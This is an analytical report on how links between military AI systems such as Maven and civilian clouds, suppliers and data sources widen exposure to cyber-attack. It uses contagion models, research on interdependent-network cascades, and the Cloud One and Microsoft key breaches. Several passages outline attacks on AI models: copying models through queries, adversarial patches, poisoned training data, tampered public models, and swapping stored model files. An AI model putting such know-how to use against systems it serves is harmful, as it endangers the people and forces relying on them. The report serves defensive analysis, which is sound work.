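# How links between military AI and civilian systems widen exposure to cyber-attack

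## What connects military AI to civilian systems

Military AI is software trained on data to do tasks for an armed force, such as sorting intelligence, proposing targets, steering a drone or predicting when a truck will need a new part. Little of it is entirely military. Companies write much of the software and train many of the models, often for civilian customers first. Some of the data comes from public sources, and private firms own or run part of the computers and networks that store and carry it. An intruder, a false input or a breakdown can pass through any of these connections from a civilian system to a military one, or the other way.

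A system's *attack surface* is every point where an outsider could enter it, take data from it or influence it. This includes login pages and also cameras, because anyone in front of a camera can influence what the system receives. A system is *compromised* when an attacker can read, alter or stop part of it.

A *trust relationship* is an arrangement by which one system accepts another's data, software or credentials without checking them again. Every large organisation needs such arrangements. An office computer, for example, installs its manufacturer's updates because they carry the manufacturer's digital signature, without anyone in the office reading the code. An intruder inside the manufacturer may therefore be able to send the office any code they like. In *lateral movement*, an intruder goes from the first system they entered to others connected to it. Even if the first system holds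 nothing of interest, it is useful to the intruder if other systems accept its data or passwords.

### From sensor to decision

The Maven Smart System is a convenient example because the US military uses it heavily and officials discuss it publicly. It is a *decision-support system*, software that collects and analyses data and recommends actions to a commander. The US government owns Maven, and the American company Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The system therefore involves a civilian firm even before it receives any data.

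Maven's data comes from intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds. Officials told reporters that it processes about six million pages of text a day. The drone video is military in origin, but the text probably comes from both military and civilian sources. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a survey of risks published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2023, cites an estimate that open-source intelligence makes up 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence activity in many countries. This intelligence is drawn from material that anyone can obtain, such as news and social media. If the estimate is roughly right for the United States, civilians may have published a good part of the text Maven processes.

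Until October 2026, only certain Marine Corps units could use Maven, and only over SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every command in the service, including the reserves, through any applicable network. This does not by itself connect the networks. Terrill quotes the service as saying that Marines get accounts only in "those domains they have authorized access", and an armed force can run a separate copy of a program on each network. But each added network brings its own users and devices, and an attacker who steals an account on any of them could use it to get into the copy that runs there.

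The military keeps some of its computing separate from civilian systems. James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train an AI model on classified data in commercial data centres. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, which would build data centres that the government owns and contractors operate. The separation concerns ownership and secrecy, and a company's staff would still run the machines.

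The Pentagon develops its models partly in-house. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described the department as developing algorithms and deploying them in Maven. Puscas notes that developers in the wider field commonly adapt a large corporation's model, because training one from scratch takes so much data and computing power.

A NATO official told Politico that Palantir's software can search satellite images to identify a target, recommend a weapon, estimate how much ammunition the strike will take and automatically order replacements. The last step connects a targeting tool to a supply chain, a link that is easy to overlook. The account comes second-hand, through *В НАТО признались, что управляют боевыми операциями с помощью ИИ Palantir* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, so the details deserve some caution.

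A person then acts on the system's output. US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of about one target every three minutes. Many people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, but it does suggest that people had little time to notice a false report or a doctored image.

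Human operators can be a weak check on a computer's decisions. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. No attacker was involved, but the same crews would have had to catch any error an attacker had planted. They had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, their displays were confusing, and they had too little training. Investigators found that they had trusted the system "without question".

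### Loss of secrecy, false data and loss of service

An attacker who has compromised a system can read it, alter it or stop it, causing loss of secrecy, false data or behaviour, or loss of service. Specialists call these attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively. Puscas groups attacks on AI the same way, and some look quite unlike ordinary hacking.

An attacker can build a close copy of a model without opening any of its files, by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. Related techniques let an attacker test whether a particular record was in the model's training data, or reconstruct what a typical training example looks like. Where a military has trained a model on classified images, either result would leak intelligence even if nobody had stolen an image.

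Policymakers have focused most on false behaviour, and much of the evidence for it comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with subtle changes to its surface, and an image-recognition program classified it as a rifle from many angles. In another, researchers designed patches that stopped automatic detectors from finding military aircraft in aerial photographs. They added the patches only to the images, not to real aircraft, so the result is only suggestive evidence that the method would work on the battlefield.

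The consequences of such an attack in war are so far hypothetical. In one scenario from Puscas, an intruder changes which categories count as "enemy" in the data a combat drone relies on. The drone reports civilian buses as military vehicles, and the operators, short of time and reassured by the system's high confidence score, approve the strikes.

Loss of service can mean that a system stops or only that it slows down. In a "sponge attack", the attacker feeds a neural network inputs that make it use as much energy and time as possible. The delay matters much more in a system that has to interpret its surroundings in real time than it does in an office. Service can also fail without an attack, because a data centre loses power or a supplier and its customer have a dispute.

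Operators usually notice an outage at once, but they may not notice that a model has been copied or subtly altered, because copying doesn't interrupt the owner's service and an altered model may still give plausible answers. Puscas points out that people who supervise a weapon remotely may take even longer to realise something is wrong with it.

### Four kinds of link

Four kinds of link connect military AI to civilian systems, either directly or through other military systems. The links differ in what the two sides share, and so in what an intruder would have to compromise.

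The most obvious link is shared computing. A commercial cloud is a large pool of computers that many customers use over a network. An armed force that rents capacity on one runs its programs on equipment that a company built and administers. The provider separates its customers with software and sometimes with separate buildings. But its administrators and management tools have access across those partitions, so a compromise or fault at that level can affect many customers at once.

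Shared models and software can spread weaknesses between military and civilian systems even when the two have no live connection. A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, civilian and military. A flaw in the original can carry over into each adaptation. Puscas describes how an attacker could tamper with a publicly available model and wait for developers to download it, or how an outside firm hired to train a model could deliberately teach a drone to misclassify targets. An attacker could also break into the company that develops the drone and study the model to work out how to fool it. If a fleet of drones runs the same code, an attacker who can seize one may be able to seize all of them. Puscas takes this last point from a 2018 paper by Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation.

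Civilian data and communications are another link. Armed forces read public websites, buy satellite images from companies, and send messages over cables and satellites that companies own. An attacker could exploit these links without breaking into a military system, by altering public data that software firms build their models on or by publishing false information where an intelligence system will collect it.

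The last kind of link connects military systems to one another. Sensors feed command posts, command posts draw on supply records, and one ally's network passes reports to another's. These links need not involve anything civilian, but they can spread an intrusion that began elsewhere. If a supply office uses commercial software and a targeting system accepts the office's stock figures without checking them, an intruder who compromised the software could influence the choice of weapons without breaking into the targeting system. This example is hypothetical, but its elements are ordinary. The Marine Corps, for instance, has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so reports from the field now pass through the same platform that helps commanders make decisions.

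### Deployments in late 2026

These links matter because military AI has grown well beyond trials. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to take Maven to thousands of users at five of the US military's combatant commands, the headquarters that direct its operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Officials quoted by Harper said Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on the contract to more than $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026 its deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with a permanent place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

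Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Defenders therefore have fewer programs to watch and fewer improvised connections between them, but a single failure can now disrupt several tasks that used to run on separate systems.

By July 2026 NATO was also using Maven to track Russian forces, analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to a Times report relayed by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the NATO command responsible for modernising its forces, told Politico that the alliance had no viable alternative to Palantir's combat AI.

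Some Europeans worry that this kind of dependence might let whoever controls the supplier turn the system off, a risk separate from hacking. Palantir denied in October 2026 that either it or the US government could do so, Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Palantir versichert Europa*, but this is a supplier's assurance about its own product. Germany's armed forces have chosen not to use the software. Poland, by contrast, signed a contract with Palantir in late November for Maven to support its military's decisions, Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

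The Pentagon, NATO and Poland have all chosen the same company's product. An intruder who tampered with the software at the developer might therefore compromise all three, even if their installations are not connected. Sharing a product does not by itself mean that the installations exchange data, or that an intruder in one could reach the others.

The assistants on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's service for general-purpose AI, are plainly civilian in origin. The department announced the service in December 2025 for more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. It had almost 1.7 million users by the beginning of July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but it did not become available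 until 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Grok, from Starshield AI, arrived on the same day.

The Pentagon uses special versions of Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini with restricted access. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. They mostly support paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. A single travel form would be of little use to a spy, but several thousand could show which units are moving and when.

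Anthropic's Claude was also meant to be on the service. The company wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge ruled that the designation and the actions that followed were illegal. The dispute shows that military users can lose a commercial model on short notice even without an intrusion or technical fault.

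### How the concern reached the United Nations

UNIDIR, an autonomous research institute within the United Nations, published a survey in 2023, before most of these deployments existed, to help diplomats find measures that would build confidence between states. In it, Puscas warned that as militaries fit AI components into larger systems, the interactions may create new vulnerabilities, "including more possible entry points for cyberattacks". The warning draws on a 2020 paper by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz about testing, and is based on why large combinations of software are hard to check rather than on a count of break-ins.

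Two years later the institute returned to the subject. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications*, wrote that new failures and cyber vulnerabilities can emerge when AI goes into "systems of systems", that is, systems whose parts are complete systems themselves. Their footnote for this leads back to Puscas, so the two documents amount to one argument made twice. (Microsoft, which sells cloud services to armed forces, is among the funders of both.)

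The later document is more explicit about the civilian origins of military AI. It says military logistics often adapts civilian AI for uses such as transport and inventory management, and calls this a prime example of the blurred lines between military and civilian AI. It also argues that adversaries threaten back-office systems just as they threaten front-line ones, because an armed force cannot mobilise without its back office. It expects allies to share models and training data, although a system that performs well in a desert may do badly in snow. An ally that adopts a shared model or dataset can therefore take on its weaknesses, even if nobody has tampered with it.

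In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, the first UN resolution on AI in the military domain. It gave states and other organisations the chance to submit views for a report by the Secretary-General, which appeared in 2025 as document A/80/78. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that states discussing military AI have raised concerns about the use of AI to flood the information space with false or misleading data and so disrupt decision-making. An attacker who did this would need access only to the public sources that military analysts and their software read, not to a military network.

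## Why more connections mean more ways in

Connected systems can be drawn as points, with a line between any two that have a trust relationship. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n systems, so ten systems can have up to 45 lines and twenty can have up to 190. Doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of possible lines. A line can represent one route or two, because trust often runs only one way, as when an office computer trusts the manufacturer whose updates it installs.

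Most possible connections don't exist in practice, but a large network still has far too many real ones for anyone to check by eye. Much research on how intruders move between machines uses records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab. The records cover 58 days of activity by 12,425 users on 17,684 machines, according to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper on AI tools for security teams. Those machines form about 156 million pairs. To decide which machine to disconnect after a break-in, a defender has to know which accounts log in to which of the machines connected to the one the intruder controls.

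### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A military system has a 1% chance each year that an intruder compromises it directly. It also has ten civilian-facing neighbours, such as a supplier's ordering system. Each neighbour has a 5% yearly chance of compromise, and an intruder inside one has a 20% chance of getting from there into the military system. The chance that any particular neighbour becomes a way in is therefore 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The military system escapes only if the direct attack and all ten indirect routes fail. If the routes are independent, the chance that it falls during the year is

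1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 10.5%.

Each of the ten neighbours adds about as much risk as a direct attack. Even if the military removed the direct risk, the total would only fall to 9.6%. Cutting the chance that a breach spreads from a neighbour from 20% to 2% would instead bring the total down to about 2%. Zero trust, which checks every request for access wherever it comes from, and cross-domain solutions, gateways that pass only approved data between networks of different secrecy levels, are meant to reduce that chance. Ten more neighbours of the same kind, with no better controls, would raise the original total to about 19%.

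The calculation covers only the last step into the military system, whereas a real intruder may take several. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) proposes a score for longer routes, which is the average chance, over all pairs of machines, that an intruder can get from one to the other within a set number of steps. The score is near 0 when the owner has divided the network into well-separated parts, and near 1 when the network is "flat", so that an intruder can go almost anywhere. Because the score is an average, a network with a low score could still have a short path to the machine that matters most.

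### Shared suppliers

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several systems fail at once because they share one component. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten systems each have a 1% yearly chance of compromise through a supplier, and that a compromised supplier always means a compromised customer.

| | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of systems compromised | 0.1 | 0.1 |
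| Chance that at least one falls | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fall | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The expected loss is the same, and the shared supplier makes a year with no losses more likely. But an armed force that could manage with nine of its ten systems might not manage with none, in which case the last row matters most.

A common-cause failure occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at many organisations at once, with no attacker involved. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a paper on insurance, cites the incident to support the hypothesis that cyber losses follow a power law, in which the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α). If α were 2, an event ten times as large would be only a hundred times rarer. Insurers and military commanders could then learn little from a run of small incidents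 about how severe the worst one might be.

The table probably makes both arrangements look safer than they are. It gives the shared supplier the same 1% chance as any other, although an attacker has more to gain there. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a shared provider becomes a more valuable target as more institutions depend on it, so past some threshold a rational attacker concentrates on the provider. This result is theoretical, and its parameters are illustrative. A shared supplier can also fix a flaw for everyone in one place. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of vulnerable components in construction software, concludes that shared components create correlated exposure but also make a coordinated repair possible, if the industry can organise one.

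The 10⁻²⁰ figure for separate suppliers is much too optimistic, because people and machines that work separately still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. When 48 AI-written versions were run on a million random inputs, at least two versions failed on 429 of them, against about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

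Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures. But the inputs were random, and an attacker would search for the shared flaw. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable. An armed force that buys models from two AI companies may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expected.

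### The spread threshold

Suppose that each compromised system leads an intruder, on average, to R others. The first intrusion then leads to R more, those to R², and so on. As long as R is below 1, the mean total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

Counting the first, that makes two systems when R is 0.5, five when R is 0.8 and twenty when R is 0.95. A small increase in connection therefore matters much more near the threshold of 1 than far below it. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit. An outbreak may still die out early by luck, but otherwise it grows until it runs short of new systems or the defenders intervene. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies the same threshold to AI agents that infect one another.

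In the worked example, if every system had ten neighbours and a 20% chance of passing an intruder to each, R would be about 2. Cutting the chance to 2% would lower R to about 0.2, and the average intrusion would reach 1.25 systems. The change that protects the military system would therefore also cause intrusions to die out in the surrounding network.

Defenders can also lower R by cleaning up faster. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which simulates the compromise of an AI vendor that serves banks, uses the formula R = αk/γ, where α is the chance of infecting a given neighbour in one time step, k is the number of neighbours and γ is the share of infected vendors that recover in each step. With α at 0.10, k at 41 and γ at 0.18, R is about 22.8. Even if every infected vendor recovered in one step, R would be 4.1, so in this model fast clean-up cannot stop the spread unless defenders also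 remove links or make them safer. However, the model uses a broad definition of a link, connecting any two vendors that share a bank, whether or not either trusts the other. The simulated outbreak also slows by itself as uninfected vendors run out.

Lateral movement gives defenders one of their better chances to notice an intrusion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites 2024 data in which a lateral-movement detector spotted 44% of ransomware attacks. It adds that small and medium-sized firms often have flat networks and are less likely to have well-staffed security teams. Detection is difficult even for large organisations, because intruders use the same remote-management tools as the staff. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) notes that systems trained to flag unusual behaviour tend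 to raise many false alarms over rare but legitimate work.

A single R also averages over large differences between organisations. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) fits an epidemic model to LockBit ransomware attacks between May and July 2024. In the model, the rate of spread depends on a firm's size and fluctuates over time, and the model distinguishes infection by a sister company from infection by outsiders. If the subsidiaries of one defence contractor share passwords, an intrusion could spread to all of them even when the average R is below 1 and it dies out everywhere else.

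### Networks that depend on each other

Damage can also spread without an intruder when two networks depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, Nature, 2010) models this with two networks of equal size. Each node in network A and its partner in network B need each other to work, as a power station might need a communications server that itself needs power. The model starts by removing a random share of A's nodes, which makes their partners in B fail. Some of B's remaining nodes are then cut off from the main body of their network. These nodes count as failed too, so their partners in A fail, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

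For networks with random links, and an average of ⟨k⟩ links per node, a large working core survives only if the share of nodes left after the initial removal is above

p_c = 1/[2⟨k⟩f(1 − f)] ≈ 2.4554/⟨k⟩,

where f ≈ 0.28467 is the solution of f = exp[(f − 1)/2f]. The threshold for a single network is 1/⟨k⟩, as Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a review with the same title, point out. With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes. A pair of interdependent networks collapses after about 39%.

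The coupled pair also collapses more suddenly than a single network. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011) explain why with a short derivation in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* Let S be the share of surviving nodes that belong to the working core, and z the average number of links each survivor still has. The chance that a node has no link into the core is e^(−zS). In a single network a node needs one such link, so S = 1 − e^(−zS), and the core shrinks smoothly to nothing as z falls towards 1. In the coupled pair a node needs a link into the core in both networks, so S = (1 − e^(−zS))². Just above z = 2.4554, S is still about 0.51, but below that value the only solution is S = 0. The core drops from about half of the surviving nodes to none in one step, so an operator who judged the danger by how much was still working would get little warning.

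Well-connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they offer less protection when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

Later work has qualified these results considerably. Son and colleagues confirmed the sudden collapse for random networks, but found a gradual one when both networks were grids whose links join only close neighbours. They suggested that many real networks, which also have mostly local links, may behave more like the grids. However, Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2013) argue in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* that networks laid out in space can be extremely fragile when they depend on each other. In simulations reviewed by Havlin and colleagues, the collapse was sudden when 80% of nodes depended on the other network and gradual when only 10%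 did. Emergency power for some of the servers is one way to reduce this dependence.

A more basic objection is that the model leaves out the benefits of connections. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, simulated a 2,383-node version of the Polish power grid. A control centre used the communication network to spot overloaded lines and adjust supply and demand before more lines failed. When communication nodes had reliable batteries, each added connection made the grid more robust. Added connections still helped, but less, when power cuts could disable some communication nodes. More connections made the grid weaker only in the most pessimistic scenario, in which a power node shut down as soon as its communication partner failed.

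The disagreement extends to the best-known example, the blackout that hit Italy in September 2003. Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with this blackout, assuming that every server depended on the nearest power station. Korkali and colleagues reply that communication failures reportedly slowed repairs, which made the blackout longer but did not make it spread further. They add that grid operators use their own control networks, mostly with battery backup, rather than the public internet.

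How much a lost connection matters depends on whether the system stops working or only loses some help. A headquarters whose staff can still plan by hand when its decision-support system fails is like the grid with batteries, while one whose staff have forgotten how is closer to the pessimistic version.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a few links between networks reduced a network's largest failures, because it could pass excess load to its neighbours. Too many links made large failures more frequent, because the neighbours' overloads spread into the network.

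### Tests on real infrastructure

Most of these models remove nodes at random, but attackers choose their targets. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, measured how much difference this makes on a map of 275 European internet exchange points, the sites where networks hand traffic to one another, and 984 electricity substations that probably supply them. The exchanges occupy 552 buildings, and the researchers counted each exchange's presence in each building separately. Half of these presences lost mains power after 780 substations (79%) failed in random order, but after 159 (16%) when the most widely shared substations failed first. On randomly shuffled maps, the targeted order needed 34 to 39%, so the real dependence is more concentrated than chance would produce.

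These results come from simulations of power loss, not hacking, on a real map. They also depend on a guess about supply, because operators don't publish which substation feeds which building. Shreedhar and colleagues counted a building as dark only when all of its nearest substations, up to three, had failed. When they assumed a single supplier for each building, the targeted order needed only 12.5% of substations.

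A direct count of links can miss most of the danger. When Shreedhar and colleagues removed the 5% of substations most central to the grid, only 0.1% of exchange presence lost power directly. But the removal split the grid into islands, and between 9% and 52% of exchange presence then lost power, depending on how many islands could balance their own supply and demand. Only five of these central substations were among the 159 most widely shared, so protecting those 159 would leave almost all the central ones unprotected.

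Defenders can also limit the effects of a failure. The industry standard requires data centres to keep enough fuel for 12 hours, which covers most grid failures. That would not have been enough in Spain in April 2025, when the grid took 16 hours to recover. Eight operators still kept their data centres in Spain and Portugal running, because they had extra fuel or local power returned early. Traffic at four major exchanges nevertheless fell by 33 to 70%.

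Shreedhar and colleagues also simulated an attacker who picks ten substations after seeing which ones the defender has backed up. With no backup, the best attack cut off 167 of 1,392 exchange presences, all in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. When the defender backed up the top ten substations on the best standard ranking, the attacker could still cut off 80. Choosing which substations to back up by anticipating the attacker's response reduced that to 47, and the attack moved to Stockholm and Zurich.

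Coupled systems do not always fail catastrophically. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) simulated outages calibrated to real ones and found that communication equipment failures generally grew with the area damaged, with no runaway collapse of the wider network.

Researchers have much less evidence about connections that involve AI. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure and found only 23 that dealt with spread from one system to another. They think a compromised foundation model could plausibly affect many operators at once, but say the evidence on such spread is sparse, partly because the spread is hard to observe. They also caution that the number of sources on a danger does not show how often it occurs.

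## Shared cloud platforms and administrator access

A cloud provider rents the same physical computers to many customers at once. Software called a *hypervisor* divides each computer into *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers with their own memory and storage. A program in one virtual machine normally cannot access the others, even when they run on the same chip. Network rules keep customers' traffic apart, and encryption protects their stored files.

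An intruder who found a flaw in the hypervisor could move from one customer's virtual machine to another's. According to Security Magazine, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said in 2020 that such flaws were especially severe but difficult and expensive to find and exploit, which limited their use to advanced attackers. AI models have since become much better at finding software flaws, so the cost has probably fallen. But an intruder may not need such a flaw, because administrators' tools can already reach different customers' machines.

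These tools belong to the *control plane*, the layer of a cloud platform from which administrators create, configure and give access to everything that runs on it. The term comes from network routers, where the control plane creates and distributes the rules that the data plane follows when it moves packets of data. *Control planes and data planes*, a page of technical documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), applies the same distinction to AWS's own products. Launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action, while the running machine belongs to the data plane. In a military AI service, an administrator would use the control plane to choose who may query a model, and the data plane would produce the answers. AWS adds in another guide that control planes tend to have more components and dependencies, so more can go wrong in them.

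The control plane relies on identity and access management, the service that records each account and what it may do. *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (NSA, 2020) lists it among four services common to most clouds. Provider and customer share responsibility for security, and the NSA (2024) advises customers to hold the provider accountable for its part and carry out their own. An armed force that rents a well-defended cloud can therefore still expose itself by giving an account too much access.

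### From a software flaw to the whole platform

In a hypothetical case, an armed force runs fifty applications on one platform, and an outsider finds a flaw in the web page where staff request new servers. The example uses only ordinary features of cloud platforms.

The flaw lets the intruder run commands as the program behind the page. That program has its own account because it has to create servers and give people access to them. If the account can also change permissions, the intruder can use it to become an administrator. The platform's security checks then no longer stop the intruder, because every request comes from an account with the right permissions.

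The NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warn in *Use Secure Cloud Identity and Access Management Practices* (2024) that intruders often start by targeting a user's credentials. Some trick a user into approving a login request. Others exploit outside accounts that the organisation has given access, such as a contractor's.

An intruder with administrator access can usually get to the data by giving an account permission to read a storage area, or by copying a whole disk and opening the copy elsewhere. Encryption protects the copy only if the intruder cannot also use the keys, and many organisations manage their keys from the same control plane.

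A trained model is a set of files, so an intruder who can read the storage can copy the model, which is much easier than imitating it from its outputs. An intruder who can also write to the storage can replace the model with an altered version, which the service loads the next time it restarts. The login page and product name would stay the same, so neither would alert users to the change.

The intruder can also shut down services, change their settings, or use the platform's update system to send a modified program to many machines at once. Rees (2026) writes in *Air Force Cloud One Breach*, an article for computer security trainees, that control planes typically manage logging settings too. The intruder may therefore be able to turn off the logging that would reveal the intrusion.

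None of this requires a flaw in any of the fifty applications. Each has a trust relationship with the control plane so that administrators can manage it. An intruder in a control plane with full rights would have a close to 100% chance of getting through, compared with 20% from a neighbouring system in the earlier worked example.

The owner can reduce that chance by dividing administrators' rights so that no single account has them all, keeping keys and logs in a separate system, and requiring a second person to approve dangerous changes. "Access to the control plane" can therefore mean anything from reading a list of servers to controlling all of them.

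### The Cloud One breach

Cloud One is the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The service began it in 2017 to put its computing in one place, using capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It runs scores of applications, many of them for office functions such as pay, personnel records and maintenance. Others are closer to combat. Cloud-Based Command and Control combines North American radar and other air-defence data, while the Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System keeps track of the bombs and missiles held at more than 200 sites worldwide.

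On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had breached the platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Associated Press (AP) published its own report a day later (*Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, ABC News, 2026). The Air Force has neither confirmed nor denied the breach. Everyone who described it to the two agencies did so anonymously, and some of the most important claims each have only one source.

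| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Hackers breached Cloud One | Three people (Reuters) and one person (AP) |
| They got in early in 2026 | One person (AP) |
| Staff found the intrusion in about October or November, during an upgrade | Two people (Reuters) |
| The hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane | One person (Reuters) |
| The breach affected no mission-critical or classified system | One person (AP) |

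If both dates are right, the intrusion probably went unnoticed for six months or more. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, said in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) that the service should be able to detect such an intrusion in minutes. Chaillan resigned in 2021 and has criticised the Air Force since, so this is an informed outsider's opinion. In 2023 the platform's leaders publicly claimed a "100% success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempted break-ins, but that rate can include only the attempts that defenders notice.

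It is also unclear which contractor ran the platform when the hackers got in. Reuters reports that Leidos took over from SAIC in 2025, whereas DefenseScoop gives the date as May, apparently May 2026.

The person who told Reuters about the control plane compared it to a universal remote. In theory, intruders could have used it to check the operational status of aircraft or follow the movement of spare parts, but Reuters could not establish whether they did, or identify the flaw. Rees notes that nothing in the reporting suggests the hackers broke into the four commercial clouds underneath. They may have reached a layer that the Air Force and its contractors had built on top. If so, having four providers offered little protection, because that one layer controlled all four.

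The response was disruptive too. Work on moving back-office applications to Cloud One stopped, and some users lost their administrator rights. Staff could no longer update applications already on the platform, just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. Reuters does not explain why updates were blocked, but one plausible reason is that they pass through the control plane, so restricting it to keep intruders out would also delay fixes.

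AP's source described the breach as a minor nuisance and said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. The Pentagon has said publicly that its mission-critical operations and applications are secure. The White House's National Security Council and Homeland Security Council are still investigating.

Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that access to the control plane makes the applications on a platform "really easy to gain access to". Rajic said that personnel and logistics data may be valuable to an adversary even if the Air Force considers them non-essential, and asked how well the Pentagon protects its classified systems if hackers could reach this data so easily. The point about the data seems stronger than the one about classified systems. Those systems normally run on separate networks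 with their own controls, so a breach elsewhere is fairly weak evidence about their security.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Reuters' source described what the intruders could have done, while AP's described what they affected. Both could be right if the intruders had limited rights, or if they looked around without changing anything. But Cloud One hosts an air-defence application that should count as mission-critical, so the reassurance depends on investigators knowing that the hackers left it alone. They would know this mostly from logs, which an intruder in the control plane may have been able to alter.

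Nobody has publicly identified the hackers, and Reuters could not establish whether they took any data. The news reports neither name an AI service among the affected applications nor rule one out. An intruder who altered the platform's munitions records could still cause errors in any planning software, including military AI, that relied on them. No one has reported such tampering, or that an AI system uses these records.

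### The stolen Microsoft signing key

A better-documented intrusion began inside a cloud provider, Microsoft. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations that used the company's cloud email service, Exchange Online. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reconstructed the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

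When someone logs in to a cloud service such as email, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The email service checks the signature and accepts the token without asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can therefore make a valid token for any user the key covers.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but put this off. The company still replaced its consumer keys by hand, and after a major cloud outage linked to that process in 2021, it stopped replacing them altogether as a precaution. This left the old key usable, and Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn staff that a key was getting old.

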